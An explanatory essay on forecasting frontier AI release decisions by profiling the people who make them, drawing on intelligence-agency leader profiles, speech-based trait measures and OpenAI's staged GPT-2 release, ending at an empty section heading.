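# Profiling Decision-Makers to Forecast AI Release Decisions

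## What a release decision is and what a profile adds to a forecast

Profiling a decision-maker means keeping a dated, sourced account of how a person in power has made past decisions, what they say they want, who influences them and what constrains them. Intelligence agencies have long kept such profiles of foreign leaders to forecast what governments will do. Some analysts of the AI industry apply the same idea to the people who control frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Only a handful of companies build these models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. At each company, a few people decide who may use a new model, when and on what terms. These are release decisions, and they include decisions to withhold a model or withdraw it. Governments sometimes take part in these decisions.

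Whether a profile improves a forecast is an open question. All of these companies need money and watch one another closely, so anyone in charge might make much the same choices.

### The kinds of release decision

A company with a newly trained model can launch it, shelve it, keep it for internal use by its own staff, or make a restricted release, which gives access only to selected organisations. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before the public saw it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking ability, from 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, the company announced the model and gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

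A staged release widens access in steps. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while studying possible harms with outside partners. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places staged release among six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. A general release, which is what most people mean by a launch, is in the middle of that range. It lets any customer use the model on the company's servers through a chat page or programming interface. An open-weights release goes further by letting anyone download and run the trained model. In a fully open release, the developer also publishes the training data and code.

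These options differ in how far a company can undo them. It can cut off access to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Sometimes the weights leak before anyone has decided to publish them. In 2022, Stability AI released a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion, with the weights to follow later, and someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

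Recall reverses a release. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines it as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Delay is harder to see from outside. *Who Makes Foreign Policy Decisions and How* (Hermann and Hermann, 1989), a study of governments, distinguishes issues on which somebody decides, perhaps to do nothing, from issues left undecided because events overtake them or nobody wants to deal with them. A model that fails to appear could be either case, and only a deliberate delay is evidence of what the people in charge want.

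A forecaster therefore has to define "release" before estimating its probability. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic probably deployed Mythos Preview under that definition in April 2026, but a forecast that the public would be able to use it by then would have been wrong.

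### Who decides

Hermann and Hermann mainly study what they call the ultimate decision unit, meaning whoever can commit an organisation's resources and stop others inside it from readily reversing the choice. They describe three kinds. A predominant leader can choose alone and silence opposition, as Abraham Lincoln reportedly did when his cabinet voted eleven to one against him. A single group, such as a politburo, decides together, face to face. In the third kind, which later work calls a coalition, several separate people or bodies must agree, none can force the others, and no higher body contains them all. An American treaty, for example, needs the agreement of the president, the president's associates in the executive branch and the Senate.

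The unit can change from one issue to the next within the same government, and the same seems true of AI companies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a risky model, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. On paper, the leadership decides, though "leadership" could mean one person or several. At Anthropic, the unit depends on the argument for going ahead. One such argument is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already out there. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that if the company relies partly on this argument, approval must come from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board. A profile of the chief executive covers less of that decision than of an ordinary launch.

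Even a good profile can mislead if the forecaster is wrong about who makes the decision. When Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in 1979, policymakers in Washington believed that Iran's regime had one predominant leader, Ayatollah Khomeini. Beasley, Kaarbo and colleagues (2001), in *People and Processes in Foreign Policymaking*, conclude that it was a coalition in which Khomeini, militant clerics, moderates and the captors were still fighting over who would rule. Iran's behaviour shifted with that struggle, so on this reading even a perfect profile of Khomeini would have explained only part of it.

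In the same article, specialists and graduate students applied the scheme to 65 foreign policy cases from 31 countries, and the outcome it indicated matched the historical one in 54. They knew how the cases had ended, so the match rate doesn't measure forecasting accuracy. It also depended heavily on how much they knew about the decision process. When the student analysts had high confidence in every judgement, 95% of cases matched, compared with 47% when they had high confidence in none. Outsiders looking at an AI company are usually closer to the latter. The scheme also adds little when everyone in the unit agrees from the start, as the British cabinet did over the invasion of the Falklands.

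Hermann, Stein and colleagues, in *Resolve, Accept or Avoid*, suggest that if advisers sit with a powerful leader throughout the deliberations, the result may be a group decision. A powerful leader may also delegate decisions. Franco of Spain left most foreign policy to his ministers and stepped in only when an issue, such as the American bases, became critical to his regime. Hermann, Preston and colleagues (2001), in *Who Leads Matters*, find that such leaders tend to take charge in a crisis, in high-level diplomacy, or when the subject interests them personally. By analogy, a chief executive would probably decide on the launch of a flagship model and leave a minor update to a product team.

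Where one person does decide, what the profile should contain depends on which of two kinds of leader the same article describes fits that person. Goal-driven leaders read events through their own beliefs and treat constraints as obstacles, so an analyst needs to know those beliefs. Leaders who respond to circumstances find out where others stand before they act, so an analyst needs to know which investors, staff and officials they listen to. Researchers also use methods from political psychology to estimate such traits from the way leaders speak.

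### What a profile draws on, and how it misleads

Past decisions are the most reliable evidence, but there are few of them and conditions change. An analyst who treated the six months of internal use before GPT-4's release as OpenAI's usual practice would have forecast GPT-5's release too late. Outside testers had GPT-5 for only three weeks before its launch, as Delaney and colleagues note, though OpenAI may have tested it in-house for longer.

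Public statements are plentiful, but they are aimed partly at investors, customers and regulators. Companies can also drop written commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model past a certain threshold of ability unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". California law now forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, but it has no such rule for hints that a model is coming "soon".

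Lying in a legal filing carries penalties, and legal filings can make private messages public. But they come late, and each side's lawyers pick the passages that help their client. Regulatory filings may give no advance notice. California, for example, lets developers publish the required transparency report as late as the moment of deployment. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. These summaries would help a forecaster greatly, but the law exempts them from public records requests.

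Current and former staff see things outsiders cannot, though each sees only part of what happens. Their accounts may also be biased, since current staff may share the leaders' outlook and former staff may have a grievance. In anonymous interviews, one researcher at a frontier company praised its leaders for raising worries about AI on their own initiative. This account is useful, but outsiders cannot identify or question the researcher.

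Direct dealings with a lab leader can also inform a profile. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligent AI. In its online supplement, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, they advise governments against plans that depend on the agreement of AI companies. If a government does need a lab leader's help, they consider Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the least bad choice. At least one of the two had dealt with each of the leading lab heads, and Hassabis was the only one they had seen consistently keep his word. They call the recommendation low-confidence and purely relative, and add that people who feared Hassabis enough to found rival companies may know something they do not.

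A judgement like this is hard to get any other way and almost as hard to check. The page lists no promises that Hassabis kept or that others broke, and it includes no response from the other lab heads. Keeping one's word to a critic in private may also have little to do with keeping a launch date. An analyst should separate such impressions from inside information, which is non-public knowledge of a decision already made or planned. An analyst who has inside information, such as a launch date from an executive, has little need for a profile.

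### Money, rivals and the person in charge

The rival explanation is that money and competition determine release decisions, whoever is in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares also hold a version of this view. They argue that if Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to shut the company down, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft would resist and might well replace him, and that other developers would carry on. The argument is strongest for a step that drastic and weaker for the decisions forecasters mostly have to predict, such as a two-month delay or a choice between releasing to partners and releasing to the public.

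Anthropic gives a similar account of its own position. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says it therefore cannot commit unilaterally to the precautions it recommends for the whole industry, though it makes some commitments that apply if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. A company has an interest in describing its choices as forced, and Anthropic concedes that the situation has not yet arisen. Competition also left it enough room to keep Mythos Preview from general sale in April 2026, though it presumably gave up some revenue by doing so.

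The record of past releases fits both explanations. Solaiman found that large companies had moved towards closed models since GPT-2, while the most open systems came mainly from small organisations whose founders set out to be open. Those founders may have acted from conviction, or they may have had little to lose by giving a model away because they had no product to protect. The evidence from foreign policy is also unclear. Student coders sorted the 65 cases from Beasley and colleagues, and judged that the people deciding had mattered more than the constraints around them in 51% of cases, and that the constraints had mattered more in 46%.

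For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers, among other things, whether companies would deploy models that can greatly speed up AI research or keep them internal. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had left one; the rest came from universities, other firms and nonprofits. Financial pressure was the most common reason given to expect public deployment, appearing in 10 transcripts. A startup founder said that the labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. Government intervention came up in 7 transcripts, and business model and culture, including some leaders' belief in openness, in 6.

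That ordering slightly favours the structural explanation. The culture category mixes leaders' convictions with facts about where a company's revenue comes from, so even its count of 6 overstates how often participants brought up the leaders themselves. The counts also show only who mentioned an argument, not how much weight they gave it. Of the 20 participants with a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected public deployment, so most of those who raised financial pressure did not clearly expect it to prevail. The most common reasons for secrecy, protecting a competitive lead (12 transcripts) and scarce computing power (10), were also structural. The sample was not random, ten participants came through personal networks and referrals, and the first author alone devised and applied the codes for these reasons. The question also concerned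 only one class of model, which a company might guard more closely than an ordinary product.

### A worked example

A forecaster can include both explanations in the calculation. In an invented example, a company has finished training a model, and a forecaster wants to estimate the chance of a general release within three months. The forecaster starts with the base rate, which is the frequency of the event in comparable past situations. Suppose that 40% of comparable models were released within three months of reaching this stage. That figure already reflects the effects of money, competition and the usual length of testing, so the forecaster can use it without knowing anything about the person in charge.

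Now the chief executive says in an interview that the model is coming soon. The profile contains a record of such remarks. This executive made them before 6 of 10 past releases, and also in 3 of 10 comparable periods when no release followed. The remark is thus twice as likely if a release is near. To use this, the forecaster turns the probability into odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not, and multiplies:

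- Starting odds: 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67
- New odds: 0.67 × 2 = 1.33
- New probability: 1.33 ÷ (1 + 1.33) = 57%

The Brier score measures how good the forecast was. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better.

| Forecast | Score if the release happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
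| 40%, base rate alone | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 57%, with the profile | 0.18 | 0.33 |

If the release happens, the profile will have halved the error. Over many such cases the gain is much smaller, because some of the releases won't happen. If the true chance is 57%, the average error is about 0.27 with the base rate alone and about 0.24 with the profile.

The profile contributes the multiplier of 2. That multiplier depends on how candid and well informed the executive is about the schedule, so a profile can help even if competition alone fixed the launch date. A profile can also do harm, because chance could easily produce a gap of six cases in ten against three in ten. Suppose the executive in fact says "soon" just as often when nothing is coming. The true multiplier is then 1 and the chance of a launch is still 40%. A forecaster who moved to 57% will do worse on average than one who ignored the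 interview, by the same 0.03 that the profile would have gained if the multiplier were 2.

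## How intelligence agencies profile foreign leaders

American intelligence agencies have profiled foreign leaders since the Second World War. Some of their forecasts are now public, so outsiders can compare them with what happened.

### Hitler and Khrushchev

In the spring of 1943, William Donovan asked the psychoanalyst Walter Langer for a study of Adolf Hitler. Donovan headed the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA, and wanted to know what motivated Hitler and what he might do if the war turned against him. As Post recounts in *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders* (2003), three researchers searched the files of the New York Public Library while Langer interviewed people in the United States and Canada who had known Hitler. Langer's study described how Hitler saw himself and how the German public and his associates saw him. It then gave a psychoanalytic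 account of his character, followed by a chapter on his probable behaviour.

In that chapter Langer considered several ways Hitler's career might end, including natural death, assassination, a military revolt, insanity and capture, and judged suicide the most plausible. He also expected Hitler to appear in public less often as defeats mounted. Both forecasts were right, and Langer made them well in advance. But Hitler had threatened suicide several times, and on the first day of the war he told the Reichstag that he would not survive defeat. An analyst with no psychoanalytic training could have predicted his suicide from these statements. Langer did not know how much decision-makers relied on the study.

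The next well-known profile had even less visible effect. In 1960 the CIA gathered about twenty psychiatrists, psychologists and physicians to study films, speeches and interviews of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. One of them, Bryant Wedge, summarised their findings in a memo to President Kennedy before the Vienna summit of 1961. The panel thought that Khrushchev was an impulsive, optimistic opportunist who could tolerate disagreement, and that trying to persuade him was pointless. Wedge never learned who read the memo. If Kennedy did, he didn't follow its advice. At the summit he argued with Khrushchev about ideology at length and, by his own account, came off badly.

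### Camp David

Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist, joined the CIA in 1965 to run a pilot programme that became its Center for the Analysis of Personality and Political Behavior. In August 1978, shortly before hosting Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel at Camp David, President Jimmy Carter told CIA staff that he wanted to be "steeped in the personalities of Begin and Sadat". *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit* (Post, 1979) describes the papers they sent him, which were a profile of each leader and a third paper on how two men who thought so differently would negotiate.

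The analysts could interview American diplomats who had dealt with Sadat for years. Few officials knew Begin, but he had written two memoirs. In one he recalled arguing with his Soviet jailers over details of the Soviet legal code. The analysts concluded that Sadat saw himself as a grand strategist, hated detail and would make tactical concessions, often over his advisers' objections, if he believed his larger goals were safe. They described Begin as legalistic, provocative and increasingly rigid. One senior official thought the two men were so different that they should never be in the same room.

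Carter kept the two men largely apart during the summit and negotiated with each in turn. The summit lasted 13 days and ended in the Camp David Accords, and a peace treaty followed in March 1979. Afterwards Carter singled out the profiles for praise and said he "wouldn't change a word". In 2013 he still credited the CIA's documents with helping him prepare, according to Associated Press' *CIA declassifies documents on Egypt, Israel and Camp David Accords* (2013).

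Carter's word is good evidence that he used the profiles but weaker evidence that they were accurate, since he judged them after the talks had succeeded. In the CIA's *President Carter and the Role of Intelligence in the Camp David Accords* (2013), agency historian Matthew Penney writes that analysts had expected only statements that each leader could later cite in his own favour, not a settlement. A biographical profile from July 1977 noted that Begin had left open the possibility of minor concessions in the Sinai, but he gave back all of it. He conceded almost nothing on the West Bank, which fits both the profile and his lifelong politics.

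Sadat's flexibility had another explanation. In February 1977, a joint estimate by the intelligence agencies found that Egypt's economic troubles were pushing him towards progress in the talks, so a forecaster who had read only that estimate would also have expected him to compromise. The profiles probably helped Carter more with tactics, such as appealing to Sadat's sense of history when talks stuck on a technical point. As secretary of state, Henry Kissinger had already found that this worked. Post points out that official reports rarely recorded such observations, which could be lost when the administration changed. Much of the value of Sadat's profile lay in passing on what earlier negotiators had learned.

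The centre also spent time profiling a candidate who lost. In April 1977 Carter read the study of Sadat on a Friday and asked for one by Monday on Shimon Peres, the expected winner of Israel's election. The analysts were still on their first draft when Begin won. Other forecasts were too vague to be proved wrong. The analysts wrote that René Barrientos, the president of Bolivia, needed so badly to prove himself that he would probably "burn himself out before his time", words that would have fitted nearly any early exit from power. He died soon afterwards when he flew his helicopter into a power line, and Post lists the case half-jokingly in a footnote.

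### Saddam Hussein

Post had left the CIA for George Washington University by the time Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. That December he presented a profile of Saddam Hussein to the Armed Services Committee of the House of Representatives. Post described Hussein, whom many commentators were calling a madman, as a calculating politician who put his own survival first and often miscalculated because his advisers feared to contradict him. Hussein had reversed himself before when it suited him. In 1975 he settled a border dispute with Iran on Iran's terms, in 1980 he renounced the agreement and went to war, and in 1990 he accepted it again. Post therefore thought that Hussein might withdraw from Kuwait if he saw a way to do so and stay in power, but that he would be extremely dangerous if cornered.

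Hussein let the United Nations' deadline of 15 January 1991 pass and lost the war that followed. His forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells as they left, and he then accepted the ceasefire terms and ruled for another twelve years. This fits Post's picture of a survivor quite well, but it doesn't show whether the profile helped governments in December 1990 judge if he would pull out before the deadline. "He will withdraw if he has a safe way out" is consistent with either outcome, because after a refusal the profiler can say that he saw no safe way out. Post later attributed the refusal to Hussein's doubts about American resolve and the standing he gained in the Arab world by defying the United States. That may be right, but Post offered this explanation after the outcome was known. If he had given a probability of withdrawal by 15 January, others could have scored his forecast.

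Dekleva (2018), in *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century*, acknowledges that some of Post's predictions were wrong and that nobody has tested Post's work with rigorous outcome measures. Dekleva is a sympathetic critic, since he is a psychiatrist who profiles leaders himself and has written with Post. He adds that hindsight and cultural bias can easily affect profiles, and that the profiles' influence on policy is impossible to measure.

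### What a leadership analyst writes today

The CIA still employs leadership analysts. According to its job description, they assess foreign leaders and other key decision-makers, including those in science and technology, for American policymakers. The agency has also built chatbot versions of foreign leaders for its analysts to question. Outsiders know little about how much officials rely on any of this work. Consuelo Thiers, a political psychologist, writes in RUSI's *Bringing the Leader Back In* that both its influence and the rigour of its methods are unclear.

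The best documented product is the "visit piece", a short assessment for the president before a meeting with a foreign leader. It may stand alone or form part of the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary that the president receives, and other senior officials may read it later. CSIS's *Intelligence Advantage*, from a Washington think tank, compares 34 declassified intelligence reports on African leaders from 1961 to 1987 with 63 policy memos, public statements and press reports. At its best a visit piece covers five things:

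- the leader's personality
- what the leader wants from the meeting
- the political, economic and security pressures at home
- the disagreements likely to come up
- an outlook for the leader or the country

In 1985, analysts suggested that Samora Machel of Mozambique might offer concessions such as a symbolic naval visit and more balanced votes at the United Nations in return for more American aid.

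The results were mixed. In 1969 the CIA warned that discontent with Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia could feed "serious and perhaps successful plotting". The warning gave no date, but soldiers overthrew him five years later. Analysts were good at explaining why African leaders wanted to look independent of both Washington and Moscow. They repeatedly flagged Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, as a likely topic, but there is no sign that it came up in the meetings. In 1983 they also warned President Reagan that the Sudanese leader Jaafar Nimeiri was vulnerable to a coup. Reagan seemed unconvinced, and an uprising removed Nimeiri about 16 months later. CSIS counts this among the misses, though the analysts were right about the danger.

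Most of these checks concern what leaders raised in conversation, which is easier to forecast than what they will decide. The CIA also chose which documents to declassify, so the sample may make its profiles look more accurate than they were.

### Post's outline for a profile

Post's own profiles are longer and follow a set order, beginning with the leader's life history in the context of the country's politics and culture. The analyst focuses on formative events, so a profile may cover several years in one sentence and spend several pages on a single afternoon. Early successes and failures in leadership get close attention because Post thinks leaders tend to give them too much weight later. The analyst also looks closely at mentors and role models. King Hussein of Jordan was fifteen when an assassin killed his grandfather, King Abdullah, beside him, and Post thinks the experience probably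 shaped his sense of destiny. Such links are plausible but very hard to test. Post says the best basis for prediction, other things being equal, is how the leader acted in similar situations in the past.

The profile then covers personality, meaning the leader's habits of thought, feeling and dealing with others. Post pays special attention to how a person copes with stress, because he believes pressure exaggerates existing habits. A slightly indecisive leader may become paralysed in a crisis, and a suspicious one may start to see plots. Post describes three types in detail. Narcissistic leaders seek admiration and change position when it suits them. Obsessive-compulsive leaders dread mistakes, go on collecting data and put off decisions, but they keep their commitments. Paranoid leaders look for evidence of enemies and prefer to strike first.

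These labels come from psychiatry, and the best-known ethical objection to profiling applies to them. In 1964 a magazine published psychiatrists' opinions that Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was unfit for office. Goldwater sued for libel and won. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what is now called the Goldwater Rule, which bars its members from giving a professional opinion on the mental health of a public figure they have not examined. The association reaffirmed the rule in 2017.

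Profilers reply that they aren't diagnosing anyone. Post argues that most political leaders are psychologically normal and that profiling aims to describe how they lead. Dekleva says that current practice favours traits over diagnoses. He also objects that the rule does not distinguish a briefing for officials from a comment to the press, and that it may discourage young psychiatrists from entering the field. The Strategist's *Inside the minds of power* (2025) argues that officials assess foreign leaders anyway, so they should do it with expert help.

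The first reply is less convincing for Post's own work, since he used terms such as "malignant narcissism" for leaders he had never met. The label may also add little, because a trait that nearly everyone in a group has can't help a forecaster tell them apart. Dekleva remarks that calling leaders narcissistic is a bit like calling bright people smart. The rule binds only the association's members, but an analyst of company executives loses little by following it. A note that an executive "has twice delayed a launch after criticism from staff" is more useful than a clinical term, and a reader can check it.

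The third part of the outline covers the leader's beliefs about the world, opponents and the use of force. The analyst tries to separate topics the leader can think about objectively from those that provoke an emotional reaction. Chiang Ching-kuo, president of Taiwan, chose first-rate economists and listened to them, but Post believes Chiang could not be as objective about mainland China because of his father, Chiang Kai-shek.

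Fourth, the analyst describes the person's leadership style, meaning how they gather information, settle disputes and negotiate. The analyst also describes the inner circle, which is closely tied to leadership style, by noting who has access, who can safely disagree and who has recently left. Post thinks that leaders who cannot bear criticism end up surrounded by flatterers and lose touch with events. His unit saw signs of this in 1978, when Sadat began to say "I" much more often, reportedly refused to accept bad news and kept fewer people around him.

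The last part of a profile is the outlook, which states what the leader is likely to do under specified conditions. For example, an obsessive-compulsive leader in a crisis would probably wait, then choose a middle course that kept other options open. The outlook should also account for how much freedom the leader has to act. Post and his co-authors cite the political scientist Fred Greenstein, who thought personality mattered most when a person holds a key position, the situation is unclear, no precedent or routine applies, and the task takes unusual effort. By that standard, a profile should be more useful for forecasting the release of the first model with a dangerous new ability than the release of a routine update.

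### Leadership Trait Analysis

A full profile takes months, and some leaders come to power overnight. After a coup, Post's unit might have only a few speeches and a press conference to go on, and it then turned to academic methods that infer traits from a speaker's words. One of the most widely used is Leadership Trait Analysis, which Margaret Hermann, whose work on decision units came up earlier, developed. It measures seven traits:

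| Trait | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Belief in one's ability to control events | Verbs in which the speaker or the speaker's group plans or starts an action |
| Need for power | Verbs that show an attempt to influence or dominate others |
| Conceptual complexity | Words of nuance, such as "possibly", rather than certainty, such as "absolutely" |
| Self-confidence | Uses of "I", "me" and "my" that present the speaker as in charge or praised |
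| Task focus | Words about getting things done rather than about people's feelings and unity |
| Distrust of others | Mentions of outsiders that express doubt or suspicion |
| In-group bias | Mentions of one's own group that stress its strength, merit or separate identity |

Software now does most of the word counting. Each score is a share of the words counted. Suppose a leader uses 60 words from the list for nuance and 90 from the list for certainty. The complexity score is 60 ÷ (60 + 90), or 40%. That figure means little until the analyst compares it with other leaders' scores.

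A formal speech may reveal the habits of the person who wrote it rather than the leader who delivered it. Hermann therefore prefers interviews, in which leaders have less time to prepare and choose more of their own words. She recommends analyzing at least 50 answers of 100 words or more, spread over different topics and periods. Studies of this problem have had mixed results. Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow (2000) found differences between Bill Clinton's prepared and spontaneous remarks using the operational code, another speech measure. Jonathan Renshon (2009) compared John F. Kennedy's public and private statements and found that the public ones were a reasonable guide to his beliefs.

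Interviews only partly solve the problem, because press officers coach leaders for those too. Post also warns that narcissistic leaders choose their words for effect, so inferring their core beliefs from speeches can badly mislead an analyst. If he is right, the method is least reliable for a type he considers common among politicians.

Thiers explains that leaders who score high in need for power and belief in control tend to act assertively. Leaders whose complexity is high relative to their self-confidence tend to be open to advice, while those with the reverse pattern are often rigid. Analysts can thus use the scores as one way to tell goal-driven leaders from those who respond to circumstances.

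### The operational code

The second main measure covers a leader's beliefs. Nathan Leites coined the term "operational code" in the early 1950s in a study of the Soviet leadership, and Alexander George later turned the idea into ten questions about how a leader sees politics and chooses how to pursue goals. Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young then worked out how to answer these questions by counting verbs.

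For each verb that describes one party acting towards another, the coder records who acts and how. The actor is either "self", meaning the speaker or the speaker's side, or "other". The action is positive if it supports, promises or rewards, and negative if it opposes, threatens or punishes. In the following invented example, the head of an AI company uses ten such verbs:

| Sentence | Actor | Action |
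|---|---|---|
| We support outside testing. | Self | Support (+) |
| We promised researchers early access. | Self | Promise (+) |
| We gave hospitals free use of the model. | Self | Reward (+) |
| We oppose the new bill. | Self | Oppose (−) |
| Customers praise our safety team. | Other | Support (+) |
| The ministry promised us a licence. | Other | Promise (+) |
| Rivals attack our record. | Other | Oppose (−) |
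| The regulator threatened us with a ban. | Other | Threaten (−) |
| A court fined our partner. | Other | Punish (−) |
| Two countries blocked our app. | Other | Punish (−) |

The view of others is the number of positive actions by others minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total of both. It runs from −1 (entirely hostile) to +1 (entirely friendly). Perceived control is the share of all actions that the speaker attributes to themselves.

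- View of others: (2 − 4) ÷ (2 + 4) = −0.33
- Perceived control: 4 ÷ (4 + 6) = 0.40

World leaders in a reference group that researchers often use average about 0.3 on the first measure and 0.2 on the second. This executive therefore describes a much more hostile world than most leaders do, but also attributes a larger share of the action in it to themselves. The same subtraction for the executive's own actions gives (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.50, which indicates a fairly cooperative approach. Other indices weight actions by intensity, so punishing counts for more than opposing.

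Ten verbs are far too few for real use. If the executive had left out the sentence about the licence, the score for view of others would have dropped from −0.33 to −0.60. A larger sample reduces that kind of noise, but the score still can't easily distinguish an executive who generally sees others as hostile from one who is describing a month of hostile events. For example, the court really did fine the partner, and an executive who mentions it may only be reporting the news.

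### Whether the scores predict conduct, and whether they last

Published studies do find links between leaders' scores and their behaviour. White's *Profiling the President* classifies Donald Trump's leadership style as what Hermann calls expansionistic, based on his low score for complexity and high scores for need for power, distrust and in-group bias. White cites research by Hermann and others in which leaders of this kind were more likely to use armed force and to blame outsiders for problems at home.

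However, White set out to explain four foreign policies that Trump had already adopted, and a researcher who knows the outcome can usually find a trait to match it. Stephen Dyson's 2006 study of Tony Blair was also written after the decision it explains, which was to join the invasion of Iraq. Dyson scored Blair's answers in the House of Commons, which are less scripted than speeches, and found that Blair had a strong belief in his ability to control events, a high need for power and low complexity, all of which fit the decision. Thiers mentions research that calls Trump "predictably unpredictable", a description that is hard to prove wrong.

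Forecasts made in advance are rarer. In 1991 David Winter, Hermann and two colleagues published portraits of George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev with predictions, and later that year reviewed how these had held up. Predicting in advance is better than explaining afterward, but the researchers graded their own work, and the predictions were broad and had no probabilities. No published test seems to have compared forecasters who had these scores with forecasters who didn't on questions with set dates. Experiments that score predictions of other people's decisions have mostly studied different methods.

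Leaders' scores also change while they are in office. Renshon's 2008 study of George W. Bush applied the operational code to his public statements from four periods, beginning before his presidency. After the September 11 attacks, Bush described a much more hostile world. An earlier study by Walker, Schafer and Young found a similar shift in Jimmy Carter's last two years, around the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Thiers reports that Vladimir Putin's measured beliefs became more adversarial over a longer period, with growing frustration by the 2008 war in Georgia and a sharper turn after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

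It is hard to say how much of this is a change of belief. A president whose country has just been attacked will use more verbs of attack whatever he believes, though a shift that lasts for years is harder to explain this way. By contrast, Akan Malici and Johnna Malici (2005) found that the measured beliefs of Fidel Castro and Kim Il Sung changed little after the Cold War ended. An analyst can't assume either pattern and has to measure again, especially after a shock.

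No published study seems to have applied Leadership Trait Analysis or the operational code to the head of a frontier AI company. Many of these executives give long interviews that could be analyzed, and management researchers already estimate chief executives' personalities from the way they talk to investors. But the usual reference groups are politicians, and a confidence score that is unusually high for a prime minister may be ordinary for a founder. The verb categories were built for diplomacy and war, so they would also miss much of what matters in a launch. For example, a coder following the rules would probably leave out "We delayed the model", which describes a release decision, because the sentence has no second party to help or harm.

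## OpenAI from GPT-2 to ChatGPT: what insiders and the board could predict

People who work beside a leader know far more about them than an outside analyst who counts the verbs in the leader's statements. OpenAI's release decisions offer a rough test of how much that closeness helps with prediction, because former directors and staff have since described, some of them under oath, what they knew and when. They left no dated probabilities, so nobody can score them as forecasters, but their accounts show who could have predicted a release.

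### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. It published a much smaller version and held back the full one. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives the reason as fear that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew some researchers could build a copy, and hoped to limit how many did so at first while the field discussed what to do.

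| Month in 2019 | Size released to the public | What OpenAI said about the next step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | It would discuss the strategy again in six months |
| May | 355 million | It would share the larger sizes with partners and publish a fuller analysis at six months |
| August | 774 million | It planned to release the full model in a few months |
| November | 1.5 billion | None, as this was the final stage |

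OpenAI used the gaps between releases to gather evidence. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In August, OpenAI said that results like this made it more cautious. By November, Cornell researchers had compared different sizes of the model, and readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI said that this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

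By August, an outsider who read these posts could have forecast the final release about as well as an employee. OpenAI had published its plan and said that its partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million version might change it. OpenAI had also given some public warning of the original decision. In its 2018 charter, it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published, but it didn't say when or for which model.

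Rivals affected OpenAI's timetable less than one might expect. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, also replicated it, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Other developers released larger models before November. OpenAI kept to its staged release anyway, saying it wanted to give the field a complete test case. It could do so because it had no product built on GPT-2 to protect.

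Seven people signed the February announcement: Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Ilya Sutskever. Their names show who publicly backed the decision, but not who proposed it or made the final decision. Within two years both Amodeis and Clark had left to found Anthropic. Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the May update, also moved there.

The acknowledgements thank Greg Brockman, John Schulman and Tasha McCauley for comments on drafts. McCauley sat on OpenAI's board, so at least one outside director knew about this release decision before the public did.

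An analyst who profiled OpenAI in 2019 based on this episode would probably have expected it to be cautious with its next surprising model. The departure of the Amodeis and Clark weakened that forecast. But it would have been unreliable even if they had stayed, because OpenAI could never have recalled GPT-2's weights, whereas it ran ChatGPT on its own servers and could withdraw it.

### Why ChatGPT came out when it did

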